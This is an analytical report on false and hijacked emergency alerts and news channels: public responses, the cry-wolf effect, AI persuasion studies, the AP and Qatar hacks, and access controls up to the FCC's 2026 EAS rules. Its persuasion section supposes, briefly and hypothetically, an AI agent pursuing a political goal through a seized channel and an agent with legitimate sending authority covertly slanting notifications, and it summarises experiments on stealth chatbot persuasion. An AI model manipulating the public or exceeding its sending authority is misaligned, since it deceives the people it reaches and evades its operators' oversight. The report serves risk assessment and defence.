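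People who did act often acted sensibly with the options they had. A state legislator sat in the bathtub with his children and prayed, according to Pocketmags' *Ballistic missile threat inbound this is not a drill*. Drivers stopped inside a motorway tunnel. Students at the University of Hawaii went to the campus fallout shelters, found them locked, and sheltered in classrooms instead. One golfer decided that escape was impossible and recorded a message for his family. Hundreds of people at a gymnastics competition ran for cover.

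Others took risks. The husband of Congresswoman Colleen Hanabusa saw cars travelling at up to 100 miles per hour. Ling and Oppegaard found that frantic driving was common and that the urge to call loved ones got in the way of taking shelter. People also put family first in real disasters. Research from the 1960s onwards has found that they wait for relatives to assemble, go home from work or collect children from school, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018). This is reasonable for a parent, but it puts cars on the road when the warning tells people to stay indoors.

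### What people wrote while they waited

Social media posts record what people wrote at the time, so they don't rely on memory as surveys do. Murthy and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected Twitter posts from the 38 minutes before the correction and the 38 minutes after it. After removing reposts, they had 5,880 posts from the first period and 8,650 from the second.

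Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, expressed fear and asked whether it was true. One person sent the news to the US military command for the region. After the correction, people still shared information and expressed fear, but they also blamed the agency, said they had not known how to take shelter, and asked how they could trust the next alert.

The researchers sorted the posts by theme but did not report how common each theme was, so their study does not show whether most people were frightened or merely curious. They also selected posts by words such as "ballistic" and "shelter", so some posts may have come from people far from Hawaii.

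Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver measured the anxiety expressed in 1.2 million posts by 14,830 people who were probably residents (UC Irvine, 2019). The posts ran from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after it. Expressed anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear, or about 9% over the 38 minutes. For some people it stayed high for at least two days.

*A Big Social Media Data Approach to Studying the Psychological Impact* (Jones, 2018), an earlier version of the analysis, divided users by how much anxiety they had expressed before the alert and found that the effect varied unexpectedly between groups. Anxiety rose by 9.5% among the least anxious users and stayed high for 41 hours. In the middle group it rose by 5.6% and stayed high for 23 hours. Among the most anxious it fell by 10.5%.

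A false alarm may well shock calm people more than anxious ones, but part of the pattern could be regression to the mean. People picked out because they were unusually calm or anxious in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, whatever happens in between. The words in a post are also an imperfect measure of what its author feels. The rise across all users is therefore better evidence than the differences between the groups.

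### Ten million people and a fire somewhere else

At 3:56 pm on 9 January 2025, while several wildfires were burning around Los Angeles, the county sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the new Kenneth Fire. The warning went to the whole county of nearly 10 million residents. Officials had selected the right area, but the alerting software failed to transmit their selection and did not notify them that it was missing, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025).

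The message told people that there was an evacuation warning "for your area" and that they should gather "loved ones, pets, and supplies". It named neither the fire nor a neighbourhood, according to Yan's *A ‘dangerously unacceptable breakdown’ led to errant or delayed evacuation warnings*. A person 40 miles from the flames could not tell from the text that it was meant for someone else. The message included a link to more information, but many who tried it could not open it, according to LAist's *LA County has some answers*.

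If 5% of ten million recipients tap a link within two minutes, the linked website has to serve half a million visitors, or more than 4,000 a second. An agency that tells people to check a website before acting needs one that can handle all of them at once.

At about 4 am the next day, 12 hours after the wrong warning was first sent, phones sounded with it again and woke people, as the false alerts in Brazil had. The evacuation it referred to was already over. The county blamed phone towers that had stored old alerts and sent them when power returned. Garcia's report instead attributes the repeat to network overload, long alert durations and a lack of unique message identifiers.

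The published accounts describe fear and confusion but don't include a count of the people who packed a bag or left home. There was no mass flight from the county. The warning was only to be ready to evacuate, so it is a weaker test than Hawaii's false alert of whether people obey a false instruction.

On 1 February 2005, an alert broadcast by mistake on radio and television ordered the evacuation of all of Connecticut. Later studies found that residents did not evacuate and most often changed the channel or looked for confirmation elsewhere.

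### Harm without panic

When millions of people calmly look for confirmation at the same time, they can overload the services they are trying to use. In Hawaii, many calls to 911 did not get through, and mobile data was so congested at first that some people could not go online to check the alert. As with the Dallas sirens in 2017, people with real emergencies suffer from the delay even if every other caller is behaving reasonably.

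There is less evidence of physical injury than of distress. One man in Hawaii had a heart attack minutes after saying what he thought was goodbye to his children, but survived. The timing makes a connection plausible, but one case cannot establish it, because some people in a state of that size have heart attacks on any day. The evidence of distress includes a survey by DeYoung and colleagues, in which some people described lingering symptoms associated with traumatic stress.

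People can also be harmed by responding to a false alert if its advice is wrong. During a real wildfire, a false warning that sent people towards the flames could kill those who followed it as officials had taught them to. None of the cases here involved such a message. They suggest that many recipients would check first, but in Hawaii more than a quarter of those surveyed did not check anything.

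Rozdilsky and Baldasaro, researchers in emergency management, argue that agencies should treat false alerts as hazards in their own right. They base this partly on Ontario's mistaken alert about a nuclear power station in January 2020, and they regard such errors as failures that agencies should expect in complex systems. This seems right, because an agency that plans for a false alert, rather than only for preventing one, can have extra call handlers and a correction ready instead of having to improvise.

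### Do people stop believing the next one?

The "cry wolf" effect is the feared tendency of false alarms to make people ignore true ones. Research on the effect is divided, but Ajit Pai, then chairman of the FCC, stated it as fact after the Hawaii alert. He said that false alerts "undermine public confidence" and so make the system less effective in real emergencies, as quoted in MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018).

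The strongest evidence for the effect comes from tornadoes. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent local warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, meaning a typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study measures casualties rather than survey answers, but it covers repeated false warnings over several years, so it doesn't show that a single false alert has the same effect.

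Studies of single episodes have found less of an effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned South Carolina residents after two hurricane evacuations in 1996 and found that the first, which had proved unnecessary, had little influence on whether people left the second time. Sarah DeYoung, who led the survey in Hawaii, also says that false alarms generally don't cause people to disregard later warnings. But some of her respondents no longer trusted their local government to handle an emergency, and they expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than future missile warnings.

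That difference makes sense if people judge each kind of warning by its own record. Someone who has received 20 flood warnings, one of them false, has seen the system be right 95% of the time. Hawaii's missile alert had been used once, and it was wrong. One false message may therefore do little damage on a well-used channel, but it could be most of what people know about a rarely used one. The same would be true of the President's national alert, which has never been used.

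The evidence from Los Angeles is mixed on whether the false warning reduced trust. In press coverage, Yan reports that some residents took later messages less seriously, and a story carried by ArcaMax describes others who turned to unofficial apps or concluded that they could not rely on the government at all. But in a questionnaire study, *From fire to fault*, Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025) found that the mistaken county-wide alert had little effect on trust in phone alerts. People who had received more alerts trusted the system more. The unhappiest were those who had to evacuate and got their alert late or not at all.

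The questionnaire is better evidence about the public as a whole than a few interviews with angry residents, but its results are preliminary and come from a conference poster. The real fires may also have reduced the effect, because even people who received the wrong alert could see why the county was sending warnings. People who received an intruder's message about an invented danger would not have that explanation.

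People can also stop receiving most warnings by turning alerts off on their phones. Kevin McGowan, the head of emergency management in Los Angeles County, publicly asked residents not to do this after the second false alarm, but there is no published count of how many did. Turning alerts off could have a more lasting effect than lost trust, because people won't hear warnings that they might have heeded even if sceptical, and they may not remember the setting a year later.

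### A nervous public in November 2026

The effect of a message can depend on the week it is sent. On Tuesday 17 November 2026, American television and radio stations carried a routine national test of the Emergency Alert System, which the government had announced in September. According to *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today's Emergency Alert Test* (James, 2026), the test lasted about a minute and did not go to phones.

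A run of unrelated failures before the test made it look ominous. Microsoft services went down from 12 to 14 November, a network problem grounded flights nationwide on the 13th, and several large banks had technical trouble the day before the test. Online posts presented these events together as signs of a coming catastrophe. Some predicted a 90-day blackout starting on the day of the test, and a manipulated video appeared to show President Trump announcing one. The account that shared the video was also encouraging people to buy cryptocurrency, according to *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026).

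The day before FEMA tested the emergency alert system, it responded to rumours about the test by posting "No blackouts, no secret emergencies" (Bressner, *Stay calm — the government is just testing the emergency alert system today*, 2026). The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found more than 2,200 Spanish-language posts and articles about a "worldwide outage" from the week of the test. They had over 95 million views and 6 million interactions, according to ABC News' *Misinformation about a FEMA test leveraged distrust in Spanish-speaking communities* (2026). Those that spread furthest often had alarming headlines above articles that debunked the claim.

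These numbers measure attention rather than belief, since one person can account for dozens of views and a comment mocking a rumour counts as an interaction. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned in Watford's article against treating viral posts as evidence that the public's beliefs have shifted. He said most such theories die "on the vine". No surge in emergency calls or mass flight followed the test, which was labelled as a test and gave no instruction.

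The episode is still relevant to false alerts. People who receive one look for confirmation, and a search that week would have turned up thousands of posts predicting such an event. Tension with North Korea had similarly made the missile alert in Hawaii believable. A false alert sent during a real crisis, whether by an intruder or a malfunctioning agent, would probably convince more people than the same words in a quiet month. This is an inference, since nobody has tested the same message on the public in both conditions.

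### What shortens the harm?

Hawaii's officials knew the alert was false long before most of the public did. By 8:10 am, within three minutes of the alert, the head of the state's National Guard had confirmed with the military that there was no missile. At 8:13 the state's emergency management agency cancelled the alert, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. Congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard posted a denial at 8:19. The agency posted its own first denial on social media a minute later, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. It sent a correction through the alert system at 8:45.

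The last delay was largely avoidable. Staff spent part of it asking FEMA whether they could use the system to retract the alert, and FEMA told them they needed no approval, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). They also had to write the correction, and having those two sentences ready could have saved a good part of the 38 minutes. Their own agency now keeps a correction prepared.

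Gabbard's post helped. According to the University of Georgia, 16% of respondents had seen and shared it, and they passed the news to people who weren't on social media. But the anxiety that Jones and Silver measured kept rising until the official all-clear, despite corrective posts from her and the agency. Silver said some people did not know whether to believe the posts. The continued rise suggests that people wanted the correction from the same source as the warning. The Hawaii case alone isn't enough to confirm this, because by 8:45 it was also obvious that no missile had arrived.

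Three days later, Japan's public broadcaster NHK mistakenly told the 300,000 users of its news app that North Korea had launched a missile, and corrected the report within five minutes. The public reaction was much milder than in Hawaii. The quick correction probably helped, although the audience was also far smaller.

Los Angeles cancelled its alert even faster than Hawaii, in 2 minutes and 47 seconds, but people again had to wait for an explanation. About 20 minutes after the first message, a follow-up told them to disregard the warning because it was for the "Kenneth Fire Only", which was of little use to people who didn't know where that fire was. After the 4 am repeat, the county took nearly three hours to acknowledge the error. It has since added the date and time to its message templates so that people can recognise an old alert if it sounds again (Los Angeles County, 2025).

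All these corrections came from officials who still controlled the channel. After an intrusion, unlike in Hawaii, the public has just learned that somebody else can send messages on the channel, so they may find a correction there no more believable than the false warning. DeYoung recommends sending official warnings through several channels because people want more than one sign that a message is true. A correction after an intrusion should also go out on at least one channel that the intruder could not have reached with the same login.

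## Could a seized channel change beliefs, move markets or worsen a crisis?

Most of the harm from a false alert is over within a day or so. Some intruders want a larger effect, and an AI agent with a political goal might too. Whoever sent the BadeSaba messages presumably wanted Iranian soldiers to desert, though nobody knows whether any did. A message could have a larger effect by changing what people believe, or by setting off reactions in a market or between governments that continue after the message is gone.

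### How persuasive is AI?

AI models now persuade better than skilled people do, at least in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

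The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The researchers let them choose the policies, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, compared with about 14 points for the AI models. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, and afterwards moved opinion 9.7 points.

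Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

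In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

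All these people were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

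Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point figure alone is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the researchers found a small effect when they combined three questions.

The result was weak partly because 40% of the covert group never came across the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even after adjusting for this, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did come across it. A passing remark in a conversation about something else apparently persuades much less than a discussion of the subject. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and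 were less willing to keep using it.

This experiment is the closest available evidence on what would happen if an agent with legitimate sending authority quietly slanted a company's notifications for months. It suggests that each reader's opinion would move very little and that some readers would notice the slant. The comparison is inexact because notifications don't have to wait for a suitable opening in a conversation, so more people would see the slanted text. The researchers also point out that a small shift could matter in a close election.

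### Conversation and fixed text

A hijacked broadcast or alert is one-way, so experiments with fixed texts are more relevant to it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had some of their 76,977 participants read a 200-word message written by an AI model instead of chatting with one. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the text with one model and 52% more with another. The text alone still moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than 1 point.

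Two other studies found no clear advantage for conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on immigration and schools with about 3,700 Americans. A single generic message moved opinion about as much as a tailored message or a six-turn conversation, roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) had 200 Hebrew speakers discuss or read about five policy questions. Participants changed 18.4% of their answers after reading an AI's paragraphs and 19.2% after chatting with an AI on Telegram.

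These results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. If a fixed text moves opinion by 2.5 points and conversation is 41% more persuasive, the difference is about 1 point, which they could easily have missed. The Hebrew study had 50 people in each group, so a much larger difference could have gone undetected.

The lack of dialogue and tailoring would therefore weaken a hijacked message, but probably not by much. Length and attention matter more. An American phone alert has room for only about 60 words, less than a third as many as the text that moved opinion by 7 points. In the covert experiment, the sentences that mentioned basic income typically added up to 54 words per conversation and had very little effect. Many people also glance at a notification and dismiss it, whereas participants in a paid study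 read what the researchers give them.

The public also usually learns within hours that a channel was seized, and sometimes the intruder announces the hijacking in the message itself. Participants in the experiments had no reason to think a criminal was addressing them. Learning that a message came from a hijacker could cancel its effect or turn people against the cause it promoted.

But an intruder gets a very large audience and appears to speak for a government or a trusted company. Hackenburg and colleagues note that differences in how many people see a message may matter more for mass persuasion than differences in how persuasive it is. They also expect logins and identity checks to limit whom a persuasive AI can reach, but intruders on these channels have got past such checks.

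None of these experiments tested a short message that appears under a trusted name and is then disowned by the name's real owner. The lasting effect of such a message on opinion is therefore unknown, and could even be the opposite of what the sender wanted.

### Changing a mind and prompting an act

Emergency alerts tell people to do something immediately and rarely argue for anything, and the best ways to get people to act differ from the best ways to change their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions or give money to the organisations behind them. In the second, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

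The versions of the AI that changed the most minds differed from those that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Of eight strategies, supplying facts was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

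This suggests that a message can get people to act without changing their opinions, if it asks for something they are already inclined to do. Nearly everyone wants to keep their family safe, so they only have to believe an evacuation order to have a reason to follow it. An alert's authority could then matter more than the quality of its argument. This is an inference from petitions, though, which take almost no effort to sign. Authority also doesn't guarantee obedience, since most people surveyed about Hawaii's missile alert did not take shelter immediately.

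False messages can move money more easily than they can move people. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp about the British bank Metro Bank prompted customers to withdraw money, although the bank was solvent, according to Tech Policy Press. The rumours were plausible because the bank's share price had been falling. Even customers who only thought the rumours might be true had a reason to withdraw before others did. There is no public measurement of how people would respond to the same claim in an alert or a notification from their own bank.

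### The false Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, intruders used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, to post a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that they took over the account after phishing attempts (messages meant to trick people into giving up their passwords) against the agency's staff network.

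The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell just under 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554. The fall lasted three minutes and briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the companies in the broader S&P 500 index, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Oil prices also fell, and traders moved money into US government bonds, which they consider safe.

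The agency issued a denial at 1:12 pm, five minutes after the tweet, according to the Associated Press (2013). The White House spokesman told reporters that the president was fine, and Twitter suspended the account. WUSF's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013) reported that the Dow was firmly back above its level at the start of the day by 1:45 pm. Newsday (2013) wrote that the S&P 500 fell and recovered in about five seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the three-minute fall in the Reuters data.

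The tweet almost certainly caused nearly all of this fall. The market had been up that day, shares dropped just after the tweet, and they recovered once people knew it was false. The claim may have been more believable, though, because bombs had killed three people at the Boston Marathon eight days earlier.

It is less clear who or what did the selling. Some of the account's nearly two million followers may have sold shares, but some trading firms also used programs that read the news and traded before a person could finish reading it. According to R&D World, many financial analysts blamed these programs, but nobody knows exactly what caused the fall. Gandel (2013) notes in *Tweet Retreat* that the futurist Jamais Cascio had described a similar combination of hacked news and automated accounts almost a year earlier. A week after the tweet, Chilton (2013), a commissioner of the US agency that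 regulates futures markets, warned in the statement *Meltdown Moments* that electronic trading and social media together could make "a very sorry soup".

An AI agent that trades on the news could make the same mistake if it trusted a report because of the name attached to it. It could also do better than the programs of 2013 by looking for a second source within seconds. The outcome depends on how its operator has set it up and on whether waiting costs the operator money when the news is true.

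The $136.5 billion was a fall in market value, and the market regained nearly all of it. Investors who sold at the bottom still lost money, while those who bought from them gained. The market probably recovered quickly largely because the claim was easy to check. Reporters work inside the White House, so they could find out within minutes whether there had been an explosion. A false claim about a bank's hidden losses would take longer to disprove.

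### The hack of Qatar's news agency

On 24 May 2017, the website of Qatar's state news service, the Qatar News Agency, published remarks attributed to the country's ruler, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani. The remarks expressed support for Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas, as well as Israel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift*. Qatar said hackers had invented them. The government said it sent out alerts within 45 minutes calling the story a hoax, according to The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites*.

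The dispute continued despite the denial. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic ties with Qatar and closed their airspace and ports to it. Saudi Arabia also closed Qatar's only land border. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

In July 2017 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed US intelligence officials, that senior members of the UAE government had discussed the hack on 23 May, the day before it happened. The officials did not know whether the UAE had carried it out itself or paid someone else to. The UAE's minister of state for foreign affairs called the story "completely untrue", according to WGBH (2017). *Qatar regrets the involvement of the UAE in the hacking of QNA*, a statement from Qatar's Government Communications Office, said the report "unequivocally proves" that the hack took place. The anonymous officials' claims don't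 prove who ordered the hack, but the evidence that the site was hacked is much stronger.

The false remarks do little to explain the blockade. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had already withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar for several months in 2014, in an earlier round of the same quarrel over its foreign policy. Mother Jones' *WaPo* (2017) argues that the UAE arranged the hack as an excuse for a blockade it already wanted. If so, the governments that acted on the message used it to justify the blockade to their citizens and allies, and were not deceived by it. Even if someone else was responsible, the four governments were probably looking for a reason to act, because they went ahead well after Qatar's denial.

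The two cases suggest that a correction works when its audience has a reason to want the truth. Being wrong cost investors money in 2013, so the denial reversed the fall within minutes. The governments in 2017 had little to gain from believing Qatar. In both cases, the intruders' influence came from an existing institution, a news agency in one and a state in the other, and people outside the channel's own audience spread the false message further.

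### Would armed forces act on a false warning?

An alert on a phone does not order a military response, and the armed forces that matter most have their own ways of checking whether an attack is real. This makes it less likely that a false warning would start a war, which is the most serious fear about these channels.

Hijacking an alert system would not affect the sensors that the US military uses to detect missiles. The military requires two different sources of information to confirm an incoming missile before it retaliates, a rule called dual phenomenology, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engine, and ground radars detect the missile itself. Because the two methods rely on different physical principles, one fault is unlikely to cause a false detection in both. The satellites can identify a launch site and a missile's path within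 seconds, according to Time's *What If Hawaii’s False Missile Alert Had Been Real?* (2018).

After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, US Pacific Command and the North American command that tracks airborne threats quickly looked for missiles, found none and asked the state government for an explanation, according to a news report reposted by RallyPoint. Neither that alert nor NHK's mistaken missile warning three days later led to military action, despite the tension with North Korea. Two cases can't show that another false alert would end as well, and in both cases the organisation that made the mistake was willing to admit it.

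Some of the most dangerous false warnings have come from inside the military. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that on 9 November 1979, American missile crews received a warning that a massive Soviet nuclear strike was on its way. The crews had much more reason to believe this warning than they would a television broadcast, because it came through the system they were trained to trust.

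Some countries have better checks than others. China has built both satellites and radars, but the Jamestown Foundation argues that its efforts to react faster and merge data from many sensors could weaken the separation between them. In 2000, Forden and his co-authors wrote that Russia's warning networks were breaking down. A government with few sensors has less evidence to check a false report against, though it would still have reason to doubt one that appeared only on a public channel.

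The sensors can show whether a missile is in the air, but not whether a foreign leader has made a threat or a rival army is about to cross a border. The invented remarks in Qatar and the fake address by President Putin on Russian radio in 2023 contained claims of this second kind. Governments have to check such claims through diplomats, spies and direct calls, which takes longer.

### Public pressure on leaders

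Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020), in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, explain that the traditional analysis focused on the gap between the payoffs of striking first and striking second. A simple version of that analysis shows where a false message could matter. Let q be the probability a government assigns to its adversary being about to attack. Let N be the value of avoiding war, F the value of striking first, and R the value of suffering an attack and then retaliating. Striking first looks better than waiting only if F is greater than q × R + (1 − q) × N.

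Suppose, with invented numbers, that N is 0, F is −80 and R is −100. Striking first would then look better only if the government were more than 80% sure of an attack. If striking first halved its losses, making F −50, the threshold would fall to 50%. A hijacked broadcast could raise q only slightly while satellites and radars showed no sign of an attack. The broadcast would be more dangerous if the government already thought an attack likely, or had weapons that it would lose by waiting.

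Public pressure works differently, by making it politically risky for a leader to wait. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr write that leaders now often face demands to respond before anyone has confirmed the facts. They contrast this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the White House persuaded two leading newspapers to hold back their stories until President Kennedy had spoken. In *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) argue that Kennedy might not have had days to deliberate if social media had existed, and that people could manipulate information to push leaders towards action.

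This comparison is a thought experiment. Jablanski and colleagues themselves call the step from psychological findings to a general effect on public opinion "suggestive, but not dispositive". Social media may reveal opinions people already held instead of changing them. Their argument also concerns a stream of rumours and propaganda over days or weeks, not one message on a hijacked channel.

The Hawaii alert suggests why a single message might create little pressure. For about half an hour, people feared an attack that officials already knew was not happening. That is too short a time for anger to become an organised demand for retaliation, and leaders who know an alert is false can say so. A false claim that officials could neither confirm nor deny for several days would put leaders under more pressure, but neither of these studies measures how much more.

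Leaders can also create the pressure themselves. A government that already wants a confrontation can repeat a false message to its own public even after the supposed speaker has denied it, as the Gulf states did with the invented remarks in 2017. Better sensors and faster corrections do little to prevent this, because the government doesn't need to believe the message to use it.

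## Which access controls protect these channels?

Access controls can keep a false message from going out, which matters because some governments will exploit one whether or not they believe it. No single control would have prevented all the known cases, because they began in different ways. The intruder in Brazil logged in, the zombie hoaxers found equipment that still had its factory password, and the employee who sent Hawaii's missile alert was authorized to use the system.

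### Keeping outsiders out

Strong authentication makes a person or program prove its identity in a way that is hard to imitate. Multifactor authentication, for example, requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a device the user carries. It would probably have stopped the Brazilian intruder, if the person who claimed responsibility was right that the platform required only a login. It does not stop an authorised user from making a mistake or abusing the job, as "Captain Midnight" did.

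Network separation puts sensitive equipment where the public internet can't reach it, usually behind a firewall, which blocks unapproved connections. In 2022 REC Networks, which speaks for small radio stations, told the FCC that it had found 730 servers where anyone online could open the login page of a station's alerting device. Separation is never complete, because stations need an internet connection to fetch alerts from IPAWS and many let engineers log in remotely.

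Installing patches promptly fixes flaws the manufacturer already knows about. During the October 2023 national alert test, about 23% of EAS devices were running outdated software or no longer received regular updates. Patches don't protect against weak passwords or unreported flaws.

### Limiting what one account can do

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its task needs. An alert platform can limit an account by territory, so that a county can warn only its own residents, or by severity, so that a junior officer can make phones beep but not sound a siren. An app's operator can limit an account by audience, such as 1,000 customers at a time. These limits reduce the damage from both stolen accounts and mistakes, but only if the system enforces them, which Brazil's apparently did not. If a flood cuts off a county's emergency office, however, a territorial limit prevents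 a neighbouring county from sending the warning unless somebody has arranged that in advance.

Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to confirm a message before it goes out. It can stop a mistake by one employee or an intruder with one login. It is weaker if both people rely on the same wrong information, or if the second approves everything out of habit. The Brazilian intruder reportedly had the credentials of two civil defence agents, so this rule might have failed there unless the approver also had to prove their identity another way.

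A rate limit caps how many messages an account can send in a given time. If the Brazilian government's timeline is right, a limit of one alert per account every ten minutes would have cut the ten false alerts to two. But a rate limit doesn't stop a single false alert, which was enough to frighten people in Hawaii, and it could delay real warnings during a tornado outbreak, when many may be needed in quick succession. The limit also must not block cancellations and corrections, which an agency may need to send minutes after a mistake.

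### Checking messages and cutting off access

Message authentication, such as the digital signatures in IPAWS, stops forged or altered messages but not false ones sent from an authorised account. If someone steals a signing key, every receiving station has to be notified that the key is no longer valid.

Logs record who sent what and when. Staff can use them to find the account responsible for misuse and disable only that account, but logs alone don't prevent misuse.

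Staff need to prepare in advance if they are to withdraw access quickly. If they can't find and disable every account the intruder is using, they may have to shut down the whole platform, as happened in Brazil. They also need to keep control of their own equipment, as the radio station in Des Moines did not.

The table compares these controls with the known cases. Its judgements are inferences from published accounts, some of which are incomplete.

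| Case | Would probably have helped | Would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie alerts, 2013 | New passwords, firewalls | Signatures on alerts from IPAWS |
| La Crosse rebroadcast, 2013 | Signatures on the alert tones | Passwords, firewalls |
| Dallas sirens, 2017 | Authentication of radio commands | Protecting the city's computers |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Two-person approval | Passwords, signatures |
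| Fast Company, 2022 | Unique passwords, a separate permission for notifications | Apple's check on the sender |
| Los Angeles, 2025 | An automatic check that the target area was transmitted | A second person looking at the same screen |
| American radio stations, 2025 | Passwords, patches, firewalls | Two-person approval of alerts |
| BadeSaba, 2026 | Unknown, since the method is unknown | Checks on users' phones |
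| Brazil, 2026 | Multifactor authentication, enforced state limits, a rate limit | Signatures |

Basic security would have helped most at the American stations, where outsiders reached poorly protected equipment, but it would have done little in Hawaii or Los Angeles, where authorised officials were using the system as intended.

### The FCC's order of June 2026

The FCC recommended basic security for 13 years before it required any. In February 2013, the day after the zombie hoax, it urged stations to change factory passwords and update their firewalls. By then the hoax had reached ten television stations in five states, according to *FCC Issues EAS Security Warning* (2013). In 2016 the FCC proposed that stations certify every year that they had installed patches and changed default passwords, according to Cooley's *Deadlines Set for Commenting on New EAS Cybersecurity Requirements* (2016).

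The FCC emailed stations another warning in April 2020. In an August 2022 notice, it also reminded them that it could act against a station whose faulty equipment missed an alert. After the radio hijackings of November 2025, it again recommended patches, passwords and firewalls, and told broadcasters to check their logs for unauthorised activity, according to the National Law Review.

All three FCC commissioners approved binding cybersecurity rules for EAS on 25 June 2026 (FCC, 2026). These were the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for EAS, according to *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio* (Coats, 2026). The annual certification proposed in 2016 therefore evidently never became compulsory.

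The broadcast lawyer Oxenford (2026) points out in *New Security Obligations for Broadcasters Required by September 29* that although the rules are about emergency alerts, they make stations secure the entire programme chain. The rules contain three requirements.

**Passwords.** A station must replace any default password before it uses the equipment on air. The new password must have at least 15 characters, contain no dictionary words and not be used for anything else. The station must change it if there is reason to believe somebody has compromised it. A longer password is harder to guess, but length doesn't help once the password has leaked. Fifteen random lower-case letters have 26¹⁵ possible combinations, about eight billion times as many as eight letters have.

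A station may instead use another method that is reasonably sufficient to keep intruders out. The FCC's examples include one-time codes from a device, a secret sent over a separate channel, and a cryptographic key held by the user. It allowed these alternatives so that stations with equal or better security would not have to go back to passwords.

**Patches.** A station must install the manufacturer's security updates promptly. It may test them first if it starts promptly and finishes in a time consistent with industry practice. The rule sets no specific number of days. It also can't protect equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates.

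A station must use a firewall or similar network separation so that only authorised people and devices can manage the equipment remotely.

Stations had 60 days to comply after the order appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The FCC's *Erratum* (2026) corrected a clause that mistakenly gave them 90. The order was published on 31 July and the rules took effect on 29 September, according to the Colorado Broadcasters Association's *FCC Cybersecurity Reminder*.

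A week before the deadline, Radio World's *FCC Posts FAQ About the New Cybersecurity Rules* (2026) reported that the FCC had published answers to common questions. According to Hormell's *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes* (2026), these answers narrowed the range of equipment the password rule covers.

The FCC estimated the total cost at no more than $26 million a year. It assumed that each of 25,800 participants would need ten hours of a manager's time, or about $1,015. It considered this an overestimate, because many stations already follow these practices. But the estimate covers only labour, so a small station that has to buy a firewall and hire someone to install it could pay more.

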